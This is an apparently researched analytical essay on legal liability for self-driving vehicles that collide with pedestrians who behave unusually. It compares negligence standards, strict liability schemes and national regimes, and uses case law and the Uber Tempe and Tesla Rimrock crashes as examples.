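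Automated systems would eventually face the same test. If a self-driving Audi hit a child, jurors could consider how quickly a self-driving Volvo would have stopped, and the standard would rise as the technology improved. In *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott calls negligence liability for machines the least important part of his argument about accidents, because he expects people to become the main danger on the road.

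### Where the machine is the worse driver

A benchmark based on machines is higher only where machines are better. Abbott recognises this in an example where a self-driving car is ten times safer than a person in general but half as safe on black ice. A woman driving herself skids on the ice and causes a crash that a reasonable human could not have avoided. She would probably escape liability under Abbott's test, since the computer would have crashed too. He thinks this is the right outcome and uses the example to argue against a rival test that would treat her as careless for driving at all.

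The same reasoning could protect a manufacturer. If every system on the market mistakes a trolley for a bollard, a typical computer would have made the mistake too. Abbott leaves open whether courts should use the customary, the average or the safest technology as the yardstick. Hand's reasoning favours the safest available, but even that may be inadequate. Machines are most likely to do worse than people when somebody behaves in a way the system has never encountered. Some respondents to a UK government call for evidence in 2025 made this point, listing reacting to new situations and reading contextual clues among human strengths. The machine benchmark therefore needs the careful human as a minimum, so that a court compares the car with whichever of the two would have done better.

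Under that combined test, the taxi that clipped the woman with the trolley drove negligently even if every rival system would have mislabelled her, because a careful human would have slowed down. A system that tracked her accurately would have given her room even earlier, so the taxi's maker owes her the $200,000 under either comparison.

### Robotaxis as professional drivers

Autonomous vehicles could also be held to the standard of professional drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes made this comparison after a Waymo robotaxi struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. It argued that robotaxis should be judged like bus, lorry and taxi drivers because they carry paying passengers on public roads. People blame a bus driver who hits a pupil near a school more than they would an ordinary motorist, because they expect a professional to understand the surroundings and allow for what might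 happen. One participant in the British government's public workshops similarly proposed the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

This standard is much less demanding than Abbott's in one respect, because a bus driver also needs about a second and a half to brake. A driver with decades of experience would have hit the photographer too, and the faulty system would again escape liability. The professional comparison helps more when there is something to notice, such as a costumed crowd or a blocked pavement. The newsletter also uses Koopman's careful driver as the model for the professional, so in practice this version may be closer to the ordinary human standard than its name suggests.

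### Objections and replies

The British government received 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence, 65 of them from organisations. A number of respondents said that the standard of a careful human driver was too low. They argued that it implied accepting the current number of deaths and serious injuries on British roads, and that it was unambitious for vehicles that can detect more than people can and do not get distracted. Some doubted that the public would accept self-driving vehicles unless they were significantly safer than human drivers. Suggested standards included being ten times safer than humans, reacting faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for a person, and sharing lessons across a whole fleet.

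Sharing lessons across a fleet could matter a great deal for rare behaviour. Motorists don't learn from a stranger's near miss with a trolley, but every car in a fleet can learn from another car's. A fleet's second collision of the same kind would therefore be much harder to excuse than its first.

The UK government nevertheless proposed in June 2026 to keep the careful and competent human as the standard. It said that a higher standard lacked a measurable definition, and that many of the behaviours people proposed for it had also been proposed for the lower one. The complaint about definitions is not decisive, because the government concedes that no clear definition of "careful and competent" emerged either. Some parts of a machine standard are easier to measure. As Abbott points out, engineers can repeatedly put the same model of car in the same conditions and record where it stops, which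 they cannot do with a reasonable person. Anticipation is harder to measure, because track tests cannot establish how much a good system should slow down beside a closed pavement.

Hindsight is a more serious problem, because jurors who decide after a crash what a good system would have done can always imagine a better one. The newsletter's author agrees that somebody has to turn reasonableness into guidance before a crash happens. He would start with fixed requirements for places where the warning signs are obvious, such as school zones, active construction sites and the streets around a stadium before and after a match. Elsewhere he wants companies to disclose what the system perceived and how it responded, and regulators to commit in advance not to treat a bad outcome as proof of fault. He notes that pilots and doctors already work under standards that grew out of professional consensus,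 and that reviews of their mistakes have not become arbitrary. Fixed requirements would miss most odd behaviour, though scaffolding across a pavement might well count as a construction site.

Even sensible requirements could drive fleets off difficult streets. A company explains after a crash why its car was travelling at a certain speed, and the explanation becomes an expectation, then an unwritten rule, then a ground for liability. To avoid lawsuits, the company might run its cars only on wide, empty boulevards after midnight, when few people need them. The author has seen housing and environmental rules tighten in this way and finds the objection difficult to dismiss. He proposes that regulators state plainly that not every incident in a complex place implies fault. Commercial pressure would also help keep cars on busy streets, because that is where the fares are. Some retreat would be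 welcome, since a system that cannot cope with crowds ought to stay away from them until it can.

Cars that remain on busy streets might become too timid. One British respondent worried that excessive caution would provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively. The British draft already includes a principle of behaving predictably, which partly addresses this concern because a good system would have to be easy to anticipate as well as cautious.

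Another complaint is that machines would face a heavier burden simply because investigators can inspect them, while nobody asks a bus driver to produce a record of every hazard he noticed. The newsletter replies that investigators would demand such a record from human drivers if they could get one, and would be right to. It considers inspection after a crash fair, but not a standing duty to justify every decision in advance. Abbott's test would need even less inspection, because the court looks only at how the computer acted.

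The objection about delay is the hardest to answer. The government expects that demanding more than the UN rules do would slow authorisation and postpone the safety benefits, although the UN clause is worded as a minimum. The newsletter's author adds that a drunk or exhausted human might drive any kilometre that an automated car does not. He answers that a system meeting the professional standard would replace those drivers too, and that the argument from delay would justify any system that beat the average driver, however it behaved around children. A DG Cities survey cited by the government found that a standard above the careful human could significantly increase public support, which might speed up adoption.

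The government's reasons against a higher standard concern the approval of vehicles, and a court judging one crash does not delay any authorisation. Parliament left room for a higher standard, and the draft principles describe theirs as a minimum. Britain could therefore authorise vehicles that meet the human standard and let its courts expect more after a collision. This would reduce the delay caused by a higher standard but not remove it, because manufacturers would still allow for expected damages when deciding where and when to launch.

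## The case for strict liability

Strict liability removes the need to judge how well the taxi drove, which somebody must do whether a court compares it with a careful human or with a good machine.

The argument for strict liability begins with the difficulty of proving fault. After a crash, the company has the recordings, the software and the engineers who understand it, while the injured person may have little evidence. Giving her the software might not help much, because a driving system learns from a vast number of examples and there is often no single instruction that an expert could identify as the mistake. If compensation depends on finding one, the loss tends to stay with the injured person, who is least able to look for it.

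The company also chose to put the taxi on the road and earns money from every trip, while the person the taxi hits made no such choice and earns nothing from it. The taxi puts her in considerable danger, and she poses hardly any to it. American law usually makes a firm that blasts rock pay for damage to its neighbours' houses, however careful the firm was. Supporters of strict liability would apply a similar rule to the taxi company, allowing it to run the risk if it pays for the harm.

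Strict liability can also spread the cost of injuries. A loss of $200,000 can ruin a household. If a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and injures ten people, each with losses of that size, the total is $2 million, or two cents a mile, which the company can add to its fares or insure against.

Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) describes how, when cars were new, lawyers argued that drivers of "devil wagons" should be strictly liable, like keepers of vicious dogs and bad-tempered mules. American courts rejected the argument. In the United States, strict liability for dangerous activities mostly covers things that few people do, and driving is far too common. A driverless car that crashes less often than a human driver is an even weaker candidate. Supporters of strict liability therefore rely more on arguments about proof, fairness and insurance than on the claim that driverless cars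 are unusually dangerous.

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* limits the argument to some AI systems, depending on what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. An AI system that gives financial advice fails this test because its customers' remaining losses come from the market, which the developer cannot control, and no insurer can cover everyone who loses money in the same market crash. Road injuries fit much better, since the company can reduce them and they mostly happen one at a time. A faulty update sent overnight to ten thousand cars would be an exception, because it could cause many injuries at once.

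### Why "strict" product liability often comes back to reasonableness

American lawyers have called product liability strict since the 1960s. The word is accurate for manufacturing defects, because the maker pays even if its quality control was excellent. But for a design defect, a court needs a test for whether the maker should have designed the product differently.

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) tests the existing rules on a reckless pedestrian. The paper adapts a 1957 Louisiana case in which Mr Reuther's car hit Mrs Arnold and the court remarked that a human being "is not a mechanical robot". In Vladeck's version, the car is driverless and Mrs Arnold darts out in front of it. She probably wins if its sensors should have detected her in time under the industry's own standard. The case is harder if the car performed as well as any on the market and still could not stop.

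In states that use the consumer expectations test, her claim could succeed or fail. Years of publicity about cars that never crash might lead jurors to expect a high level of safety. But few people have a clear idea of how quickly a driverless car can stop, and a maker can lower expectations through its advertising. California's highest court has also confined the test to products for which people learn from everyday use what minimum safety to expect, which may exclude driving software.

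The other main test weighs risk against utility and depends on whether a reasonable alternative design existed. In Vladeck's example, Mrs Arnold would have to prove that it was worth shortening the car's stopping distance from 15 feet to 12. She would need an engineer to testify that the change was possible and probably an economist to testify that it was worth the money.

At this point little strictness remains. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability, courts compare designs from the viewpoint of a reasonable person, as they would in a negligence case. Casey calls strict product liability a "zombie regime" because scholars keep showing that it is dead and others keep relying on it. Some states have softened the test. Under a 1978 California decision, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed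 its risks. That makes her case much cheaper to bring, but a jury must still weigh the benefits against the risks.

### Vladeck's proposal

Vladeck thinks existing law can handle most crashes, including many that no engineer can explain. His example is Toyota, which received more than 60,000 complaints about cars accelerating on their own. Investigators never isolated a specific defect, but so many similar complaints made the cars the likely cause. After an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in one case, the company moved to settle about 400 other injury claims.

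He would reserve strict liability for failures that are rare, untraceable and at odds with the car's own design. In his example, engineers have instructed a car to avoid hitting people above all else. Mrs Arnold darts out again. Instead of swerving into a brick wall, which its passengers would survive, or braking as hard as possible, the car brakes gently and hits her. Nothing in the car is broken, and jurors might even think it chose sensibly, since it protected its passengers. She would probably lose a design claim, though the car did what its designers had tried to prevent.

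In such a case, Vladeck would have courts impose liability without examining fault or weighing risk against utility. His reasons include fairness and spreading the loss, as discussed above. He adds that money does more good spent on compensation than on lawyers and experts, and that manufacturers may innovate more readily under a predictable rule than during an open-ended search for blame.

Vladeck is less sure who should pay. The manufacturer sets the car's price and could build the cost into it, but another firm may have supplied the sensors or the code. He therefore suggests treating all the firms that built the car as a common enterprise, so that the injured person can recover the whole sum from any of them. He also considers making the car a legal person with its own insurance, in which case its owner might share the cost.

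Vladeck admits that the category of inexplicable crashes may turn out to be empty. It would also exclude many crashes that involve unusual behaviour. If engineers can show that a car misclassified a person as a bollard because its training data included few people like her, the failure is explicable, so strict liability would not apply and she would have to argue that the design was defective.

### Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility

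Kenneth Abraham, of the University of Virginia, and Robert Rabin, of Stanford, would go much further, with a scheme they call Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER). Their summary, *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Bloomberg Law, 2018), compares it to workers' compensation, which about a century ago replaced lawsuits over workplace injuries with payment regardless of the employer's fault.

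Congress would have to enact the scheme so that one rule applied in every state. Ordinary tort law would apply until 25% of registered vehicles were at Level 4 or at Level 5 (able to drive themselves everywhere). The threshold is a placeholder, but a high one. A quarter of the more than 280 million vehicles registered in the United States is over 70 million. Driverless fleets are far smaller than that, so the scheme would not help people injured by today's robotaxis.

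Once it started, anyone who suffered bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of such a vehicle could claim, whether she was inside it or on foot. She would not have to show a defect. The fund would pay:

- all medical expenses, without a limit;
- lost wages up to $1 million, indexed for inflation;
- up to $500,000 for specified permanent or long-term injuries, according to a schedule;
- up to $1 million to the heirs of someone killed.

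In return, she would give up the right to sue over the injury, even if the cause was as ordinary as failed brakes. She could still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct where state law allows them, or sue an outsider such as a hacker. Ordinary insurance would handle property damage. The scheme would not cover injuries that the vehicle's owner caused by neglecting maintenance or software updates.

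Manufacturers would fund the payouts. At first, each would pay a levy based on its market share. Once there was enough data, the levy would depend on the number and size of the payouts for its own vehicles, so a company whose cars hit more people would pay more. Claims would go through the car owner's insurer to a small federal office, probably in the Department of Transportation. Disputes would go to an administrative judge and then to a federal court.

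Abraham and Rabin would make the manufacturer pay these costs because it makes the decisions that affect safety. They also want it to pay for crashes that nobody can yet prevent, so that it has a reason to research ways of preventing them. Negligence law gives it less reason to do so, since a company that has done everything reasonable owes nothing. Economists have modelled such incentives in detail, with more mixed results. Abraham and Rabin argue in Bloomberg Law that their proposal would not discourage manufacturers from developing the cars, because the expected profits are too large and a steady levy is easier to plan for than occasional lawsuits.

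The saving on lawyers may be smaller than it sounds. In 1991 researchers at the RAND Institute for Civil Justice estimated that a true no-fault system for ordinary cars would reduce transaction costs from 33% to 26%. Driverless cars could save more, because disputes about software cost more than disputes about who ran a red light, but nobody has measured the saving. Davola (2018), in *A Model for Tort Liability in a World of Driverless Cars*, agrees that the manufacturer should be liable, but would still assess its negligence and combine this with a fund that rewards good performance, so that careless companies pay more.

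### Regimes that exist

France has applied something close to strict liability to ordinary cars since 1985. The law of 5 July 1985, known as the Badinter law, covers any traffic accident in which a motor vehicle is "involved", even if the vehicle did not cause it. The driver or keeper cannot use an unforeseeable event or a third party's conduct as a defence against the victim. Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers recover for bodily injury unless their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. People under 16 or over 70, and those with severe disabilities, recover even then, unless they deliberately sought the injury.

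French judges have interpreted the exception narrowly. In 1995 the full bench of the Court of Cassation, the highest civil court, ruled that a drunk man in dark clothing had not committed an inexcusable fault when he stood in the middle of an unlit road on a rainy night to stop a car. Somebody who behaves oddly but lawfully is in a far stronger position. The law should apply to robotaxis without much difficulty, and the operating company would most likely count as the keeper.

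Under Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle that is officially recognised as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable to anyone who suffers injury or damage. The injured person does not have to prove a defect or identify a careless engineer. After paying, the insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. Proving that liability then falls to a company with lawyers, engineers and a commercial reason to pursue the claim. The insurer may also recover its money from an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

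Germany holds a vehicle's keeper liable without fault but caps the amount. For bodily injury in one accident, the cap is €5 million, or €10 million when an automated driving function caused the harm. Utah's approved bill takes a similar approach but provides much less, a $100,000 payment on proof of causation.

The European Union still requires a defect but has made it easier to prove. Its new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products. Software now expressly counts as a product, whether it is built into a car or supplied separately, unless it is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

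The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive helps her in several ways. Once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume a defect if

- the company fails to disclose that evidence,
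- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

A wider presumption covers cases of great technical complexity. If a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give machine learning as an example and state that the claimant need not explain how the system works.

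The company may rebut any of these presumptions. It may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence. A pedestrian who behaved unusually could therefore still lose in some countries, but the company would need strong evidence, because proving that a defect was undiscoverable is much harder than proving that its own engineers had not thought of it.

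The European Commission had planned something similar for claims based on fault. Its proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's carelessness and what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. Claims against businesses that run AI systems they did not make therefore remain mostly a matter for national law. This gap matters less for road accidents in France than it would for accidents involving warehouse robots.

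### Can the crash prove the fault?

Casey, who taught at Stanford Law School, thinks the argument from proof is mistaken. An injured person does not need to find the bad line of code, because courts have long allowed jurors to infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man. He could not say what had gone wrong, but barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, so the court held the owner liable. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

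Casey compares driving software to the inside of that warehouse. He points out that the human brain is also a black box, and that courts judge drivers without calling neuroscientists. Driverless cars are easier to judge in one respect, since their sensors record what happened around them. His article begins with a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who collided with a test car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in San Francisco in December 2017. The car had begun to change lanes at 12 miles per hour, then returned to its original lane as Nilsson moved up into the gap. Nilsson sued the company, claiming that the car had driven negligently, without any theory about its code. The two sides later settled.

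Casey sorts crashes by whether a person was involved or only machines, and by whether the evidence shows clearly who was to blame. When the blame is clear from the evidence, the recordings settle the case. If a person has been hurt and the cause is unclear, the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur lets jurors infer negligence from the crash itself, so the manufacturer must produce evidence or risk losing. Most states allow jurors to draw this inference but do not require it, a few make it a presumption, and South Carolina does not recognise the doctrine. Casey expects unexplained crashes between machines to be very rare, and the companies and their insurers can sort those out between themselves.

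His evidence comes from California, where companies must report their test cars' crashes. Of about 120 reports up to September 2018, 86 involved cars driving themselves. Investigators assigned blame for those crashes without examining the software, and found the system at fault in only two. But nobody needs the code to assign blame when a human driver runs into the back of a stationary test car. The 86 crashes are therefore weak evidence of how an injured person would fare when the car misjudged her. The companies also wrote the reports themselves.

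The inference is also weakest for victims who behave unusually. It applies to accidents that ordinarily happen because something was defective or somebody was careless, such as a barrel falling on a passer-by or a car mounting the pavement. It doesn't apply to a collision with a person who suddenly stepped into the road, because careful drivers sometimes have such collisions too. Abraham and Rabin have the same doubt about a child who dashes out in front of a car.

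Recordings could establish when the car detected the child and when it braked, but somebody would still have to decide whether it braked soon enough, using one of the two standards that strict liability was meant to replace. Recordings can also mislead. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the company released dark dashcam footage, and the local police chief concluded that she had come out of the shadows too suddenly. Casey uses the case to warn against treating robots like human drivers. The video may fairly show what a person could have seen, but the car also had radar and laser sensors that work in the dark.

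Technical standards give jurors another way to judge a car without understanding its software. Marchant (2025), in *Swords and Shields*, argues that complying with private safety standards should partly protect a company and that failing to comply should count against it. American courts already treat such standards as evidence, though not as conclusive evidence. Among the standards he lists for driverless cars, UL 4600 requires a written safety case, ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, and IEEE 2846 sets minimum assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. His strongest claim is that punitive damages are hard to justify against a company that followed the best available guidance.

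Judging manufacturers by industry standards would help defendants at least as much as victims. Marchant acknowledges that industry experts predominate on the committees, that no independent body yet certifies compliance with these standards, and that no manufacturer has publicly committed to any of them. An injured person would still need an expert to show that the company had departed from a standard. A safety case also covers a whole fleet, so a company could have a very good one and one of its vehicles could still hit somebody at a closed pavement. In 2023 Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled that a manufacturer cannot use industry standards to defend a strict liability claim, because the question is whether the product was safe, not whether its maker was reasonable.

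Casey and Marchant weaken the argument from proof but do not defeat it. Their methods work well when the car did something plainly wrong. They are much less useful to an injured person who was behaving unusually, and she gains the most from not having to prove fault. The arguments about profit and spreading the cost do not depend on proof.

### When both parties were moving

Under a strict rule, the woman with the trolley would need to prove only that the taxi hit her and that she lost $200,000. The company would owe her that sum even if no human driver or rival machine could have done better.

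Her case is easy because the taxi drove into her from behind. Strict liability works best when only one party is moving, as when blasting damages a house. On a road both parties are usually moving, and the crash would not have happened if either had been absent. If the man photographing the church steps backwards off the kerb 10 metres in front of a taxi doing 30 miles per hour, the taxi will hit him, because even a system that reacts in half a second needs about 20 metres to stop. But he also stepped into its path, and a rule that ignores fault offers no obvious way to decide which of them to hold responsible.

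Legislators have to decide, through the wording of the rule, whether strict liability covers a vehicle that drove perfectly. In Britain, the insurer pays for an accident "caused by" an automated vehicle, including one it only partly caused. If a self-driving taxi drove perfectly, a court could decide that it was merely the thing the victim collided with, or that its movement was enough to count as a cause. The Law Commissions examined this wording in their work on automated vehicles and left its interpretation to the courts. Even when the insurer is liable, it can reduce the payment if the victim was careless.

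Abraham and Rabin's scheme covers only injuries that arise out of the vehicle's operation. Bloomberg Law notes that on rare occasions a pedestrian may be so responsible for the accident that the injury would not qualify, and their fuller account gives the example of someone who steps directly in front of the vehicle. The photographer might therefore receive nothing even under the most generous American proposal. Whoever ran the fund would have to decide how sudden a step must be to rule out compensation, and would probably be influenced by how strange it seemed. The fund would then be judging the pedestrian's fault as part of deciding causation.

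Crashes between vehicles are even harder cases for strict liability. If it had applied to Nilsson's collision, Cruise would have had to pay for his injured shoulder, although the police had blamed him for passing when it was unsafe. If he had owed Cruise the same strict duty, he would have had to pay for its dented car, and each side would have covered the other's losses regardless of fault. Applying strict liability only to the automated vehicle avoids this absurd result, but it gives a human driver who runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light a claim against its maker.

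Abraham and Rabin propose a fixed rule for the easiest case, a collision between two automated vehicles. An injured pedestrian may claim against either manufacturer, and that manufacturer cannot recover a share from the other, on the theory that gains and losses even out over many crashes. When one of the vehicles has a human driver, they would rather give that driver access to the same fund, or require people to carry insurance for their own injuries, than keep litigating fault.

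Under the French law, a driver's fault can reduce or even eliminate what he recovers, while almost nothing but inexcusable fault can bar a pedestrian's claim. The photographer would be paid, since backing off a kerb with a camera is far less reckless than standing drunk in an unlit road. Motorists, including the many who never hit anyone, pay for this through their insurance premiums.

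## Which rare human behaviour a machine must foresee

Few drivers will ever meet a man who steps backwards off a kerb to photograph a church. Before jurors can blame a driver or a machine for hitting him, they must decide whether either should have anticipated such a person, and the answer depends on which of the three standards applies. A system held to the careful-human standard must expect what ordinary experience teaches an attentive driver to expect. Under the higher machine benchmark, its makers must also plan for whatever they could have learned from millions of recorded and simulated miles. Under strict liability, foreseeability matters little unless a court doubts whether the vehicle caused a very odd accident.

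### Remote risks and likely ones

In 1947 a batsman at a Manchester cricket ground hit a ball over the fence and into the road, where it struck Bessie Stone outside her house. Witnesses thought that balls had reached the road about six times in thirty years. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the club was not liable. The judges accepted that the club could foresee such a ball, but they thought the chance of its hurting anyone was so small that a reasonable person could ignore it. Lord Reid added a warning that might also apply to robotaxi companies. He would not have accepted the difficulty of taking precautions as an excuse, because a club that cannot play on a ground without substantial risk to others should not play there.

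Lord Reid later narrowed the permission to ignore small risks. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), a ship's engineers had let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and burned two other ships. The risk of fire was tiny, but stopping the spill would have cost nothing. Lord Reid wrote that a reasonable person neglects even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as considerable expense. Slowing for a few seconds beside an object that the software cannot identify is also a small burden, at least if the car does not have to do it at every traffic cone.

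*Haley v. London Electricity Board* (1964) is closer to the case of the woman with the trolley. Workmen had dug a trench in a London pavement and propped a long-handled hammer in front of it as a barrier. Sighted people could see the hammer, but John Haley, who was blind and was using his white stick properly, tripped over it and lost his hearing. About one person in 500 was blind, and the Board argued that it did not have to plan for so few. The House of Lords disagreed, because blind people walk alone in cities every day, and a light fence of the kind the Post Office already used would have protected him. If 2,000 people passed the trench in a day, and blind people went out as often as anyone else, about four of them would have been blind, so the Board could have expected a blind pedestrian almost every day even though any one passer-by was unlikely to be blind.

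American courts treat rescuers as foreseeable without asking how common they are. In *Wagner v. International Railway Co.* (1921), a man fell from a crowded electric train near Niagara Falls, and his cousin walked back along a dark trestle to look for him and fell too. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York wrote that "danger invites rescue" and that whoever wrongly creates the danger must answer to the rescuer as if he had foreseen him. This rule, the rescue doctrine, applies to the person who caused the emergency. A driver who arrives later and hits the rescuer usually did not cause it, so an ordinary negligence test applies to that driver. Cardozo's observation is still good evidence of what that driver should expect. Comparative fault rules determine how much a rescuer's own rashness reduces the award.

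The law makes a similar allowance for children. In *Jolley v. Sutton* (2000), a 14-year-old was paralysed when an abandoned boat fell on him on council land. He and a friend had jacked it up to repair it. The Court of Appeal thought nobody could have foreseen boys propping up a boat, but the House of Lords held the council liable because it could have foreseen children meddling with the boat and getting hurt.

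The two courts described the same facts at different levels of detail, and much of the dispute over machines is also about how broadly to describe an event. "A man photographing a church steps backwards into the road" may appear nowhere in a company's recordings, while "a person at the kerb moves into the road without looking" probably appears in them every day. Companies have a reason to prefer the narrow description and injured people the broad one. Courts usually lean towards the broad one, asking whether somebody could foresee harm of that general kind, which makes it hard to defend a system on the ground that its training data did not contain the particular event.

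Under the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, or trust principle, German courts allow drivers to rely on others to follow the traffic rules, provided they follow the rules themselves and there are no signs that the others will not. Without this principle, drivers would have to brake at green lights in case somebody ran the red. An important exception in section 3(2a) of the German road traffic regulations requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help, so as to rule out any danger to them.

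English judges are less willing to let drivers rely on other people's care. In *London Passenger Transport Board v. Upson* (1949), where a bus had hit a woman crossing against the lights, Lord Uthwatt rejected the idea that drivers may assume others will take reasonable care. He said a driver need not anticipate "folly in all its forms", but must allow for the forms that experience shows to be common.

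Even the German principle gives a machine little help with lawful but unusual behaviour, because it concerns obedience to rules, and the woman with the trolley was obeying them. Under the exception, a driver can make allowances only for a child he recognises as one, so software that confuses children with short adults would have to treat both as children to comply.

### Assumptions written as numbers

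Engineers have to turn "reasonably foreseeable" into something a computer can use. The main attempt is IEEE 2846, the standard on Marchant's list that sets minimum assumptions about other road users. The engineering association IEEE publishes the standard and amended it in 2025. In a white paper, IEEE compares these assumptions with those human drivers form through long daily experience.

The assumptions are mostly about movement. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the method to traffic data and expressed the assumptions as kinematic bounds (limits on how another road user is expected to move). Under the standard, developers choose the numbers. A companion guide from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose them, update them as a scene unfolds and check them against how the model behaves.

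A simplified example shows how much depends on one number. Someone is standing two metres to the side of a car's path. The car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If she suddenly sets off across the road, the car misses her if it is far enough away to stop or so close that it passes before she reaches its path. Ignoring the car's length, one of these is true at every distance as long as

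speed ≤ 2 × braking × (her distance ÷ her top speed − reaction time).

If the engineers assume that the pedestrian could walk at 1.5 metres per second, the car may pass her at up to about 26 miles per hour. If they assume that she might break into a jog at 2.5 metres per second, the limit falls to about 9 miles per hour. Choosing between these assumptions is a judgement about foreseeability. Juries make the same kind of judgement, but engineers must make it in advance for every pedestrian the fleet will pass.

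People would not accept robotaxis that slow to 9 miles per hour past every bystander. It is more sensible for the software to assume that pedestrians move at walking pace unless there is a warning that someone may move faster, such as a football rolling into the road. Careful human drivers do the same, which is why the guide's advice about updating assumptions matters more than any fixed figure. A court could compare the speeds a company assumes with how people on that street actually move, which would be much easier than examining the code. However, a limit on assumed pedestrian speed is useful only once the software has recognised a pedestrian.

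When engineers cannot make a self-driving system handle a situation, they can keep it out of that situation. Its operating limits (its operational design domain) define the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has recorded two recent examples at Waymo. After finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. A separate defect could lead cars to slow down and then drive into standing water, and by 20 April 2026 the company had tightened the weather limits on all affected vehicles.

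Lord Reid advised cricket clubs not to play where doing so creates a substantial risk, and operating limits apply the same idea to autonomous vehicles. These limits work for floods and roadworks because a company can check for many of them before a trip. But people behave unusually on every kind of road and in every kind of weather, so a company could avoid them only by not operating its fleet at all.

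### Tempe, 2018

The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in March 2018, is the best-documented failure to foresee a pedestrian. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until then.

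| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
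| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept losing the crucial fact that she was moving steadily across the road. The design made no allowance for jaywalkers. In principle, the software could have predicted a mid-block crossing from her speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

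When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent stops for false alarms. By the end of it, the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make one less severe. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

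The car was still 243 feet (74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before impact. An attentive human who noticed her then would have needed about 59 metres to stop, assuming the reaction time and braking used in earlier examples. The NTSB concluded that the safety operator, had she been watching the road, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Volvo, the car's maker, also simulated what its ordinary emergency braking would have done if Uber had not switched it off during automated driving. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that the car's existing equipment would have met a higher benchmark for machines, which Uber's own system missed badly.

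The NTSB found that Herzberg's crossing violated Arizona statutes and listed it, together with her impairment by drugs, among the factors that contributed to the crash. The case is also dated, because the software was experimental and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. It still belongs here because her behaviour, though illegal, was ordinary. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and over that many trips somebody was bound to cross between junctions. The same design would also have failed to protect someone lawfully pushing a bicycle across the road.

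The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. Federal law bars anyone from using an NTSB report in a damages claim over the accident, so an injured person's experts would have to reconstruct the failure themselves.

### Rimrock, 2023

Johna Story's conduct was close to the unusual but lawful behaviour this report covers. On the afternoon of 27 November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked a lane. A Toyota stopped, and Story, 71, was one of two people who got out to help with traffic control. A Tesla Model Y then hit her and the Toyota, and she died at the scene, according to CBS News' *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system faces probe after pedestrian death*. The Tesla was using Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a driver-assistance system that requires supervision.

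The police did not charge the Tesla's driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. Glare had also contributed to the first crash. Story's daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that the case settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court will decide whether Tesla or the driver should have foreseen her.

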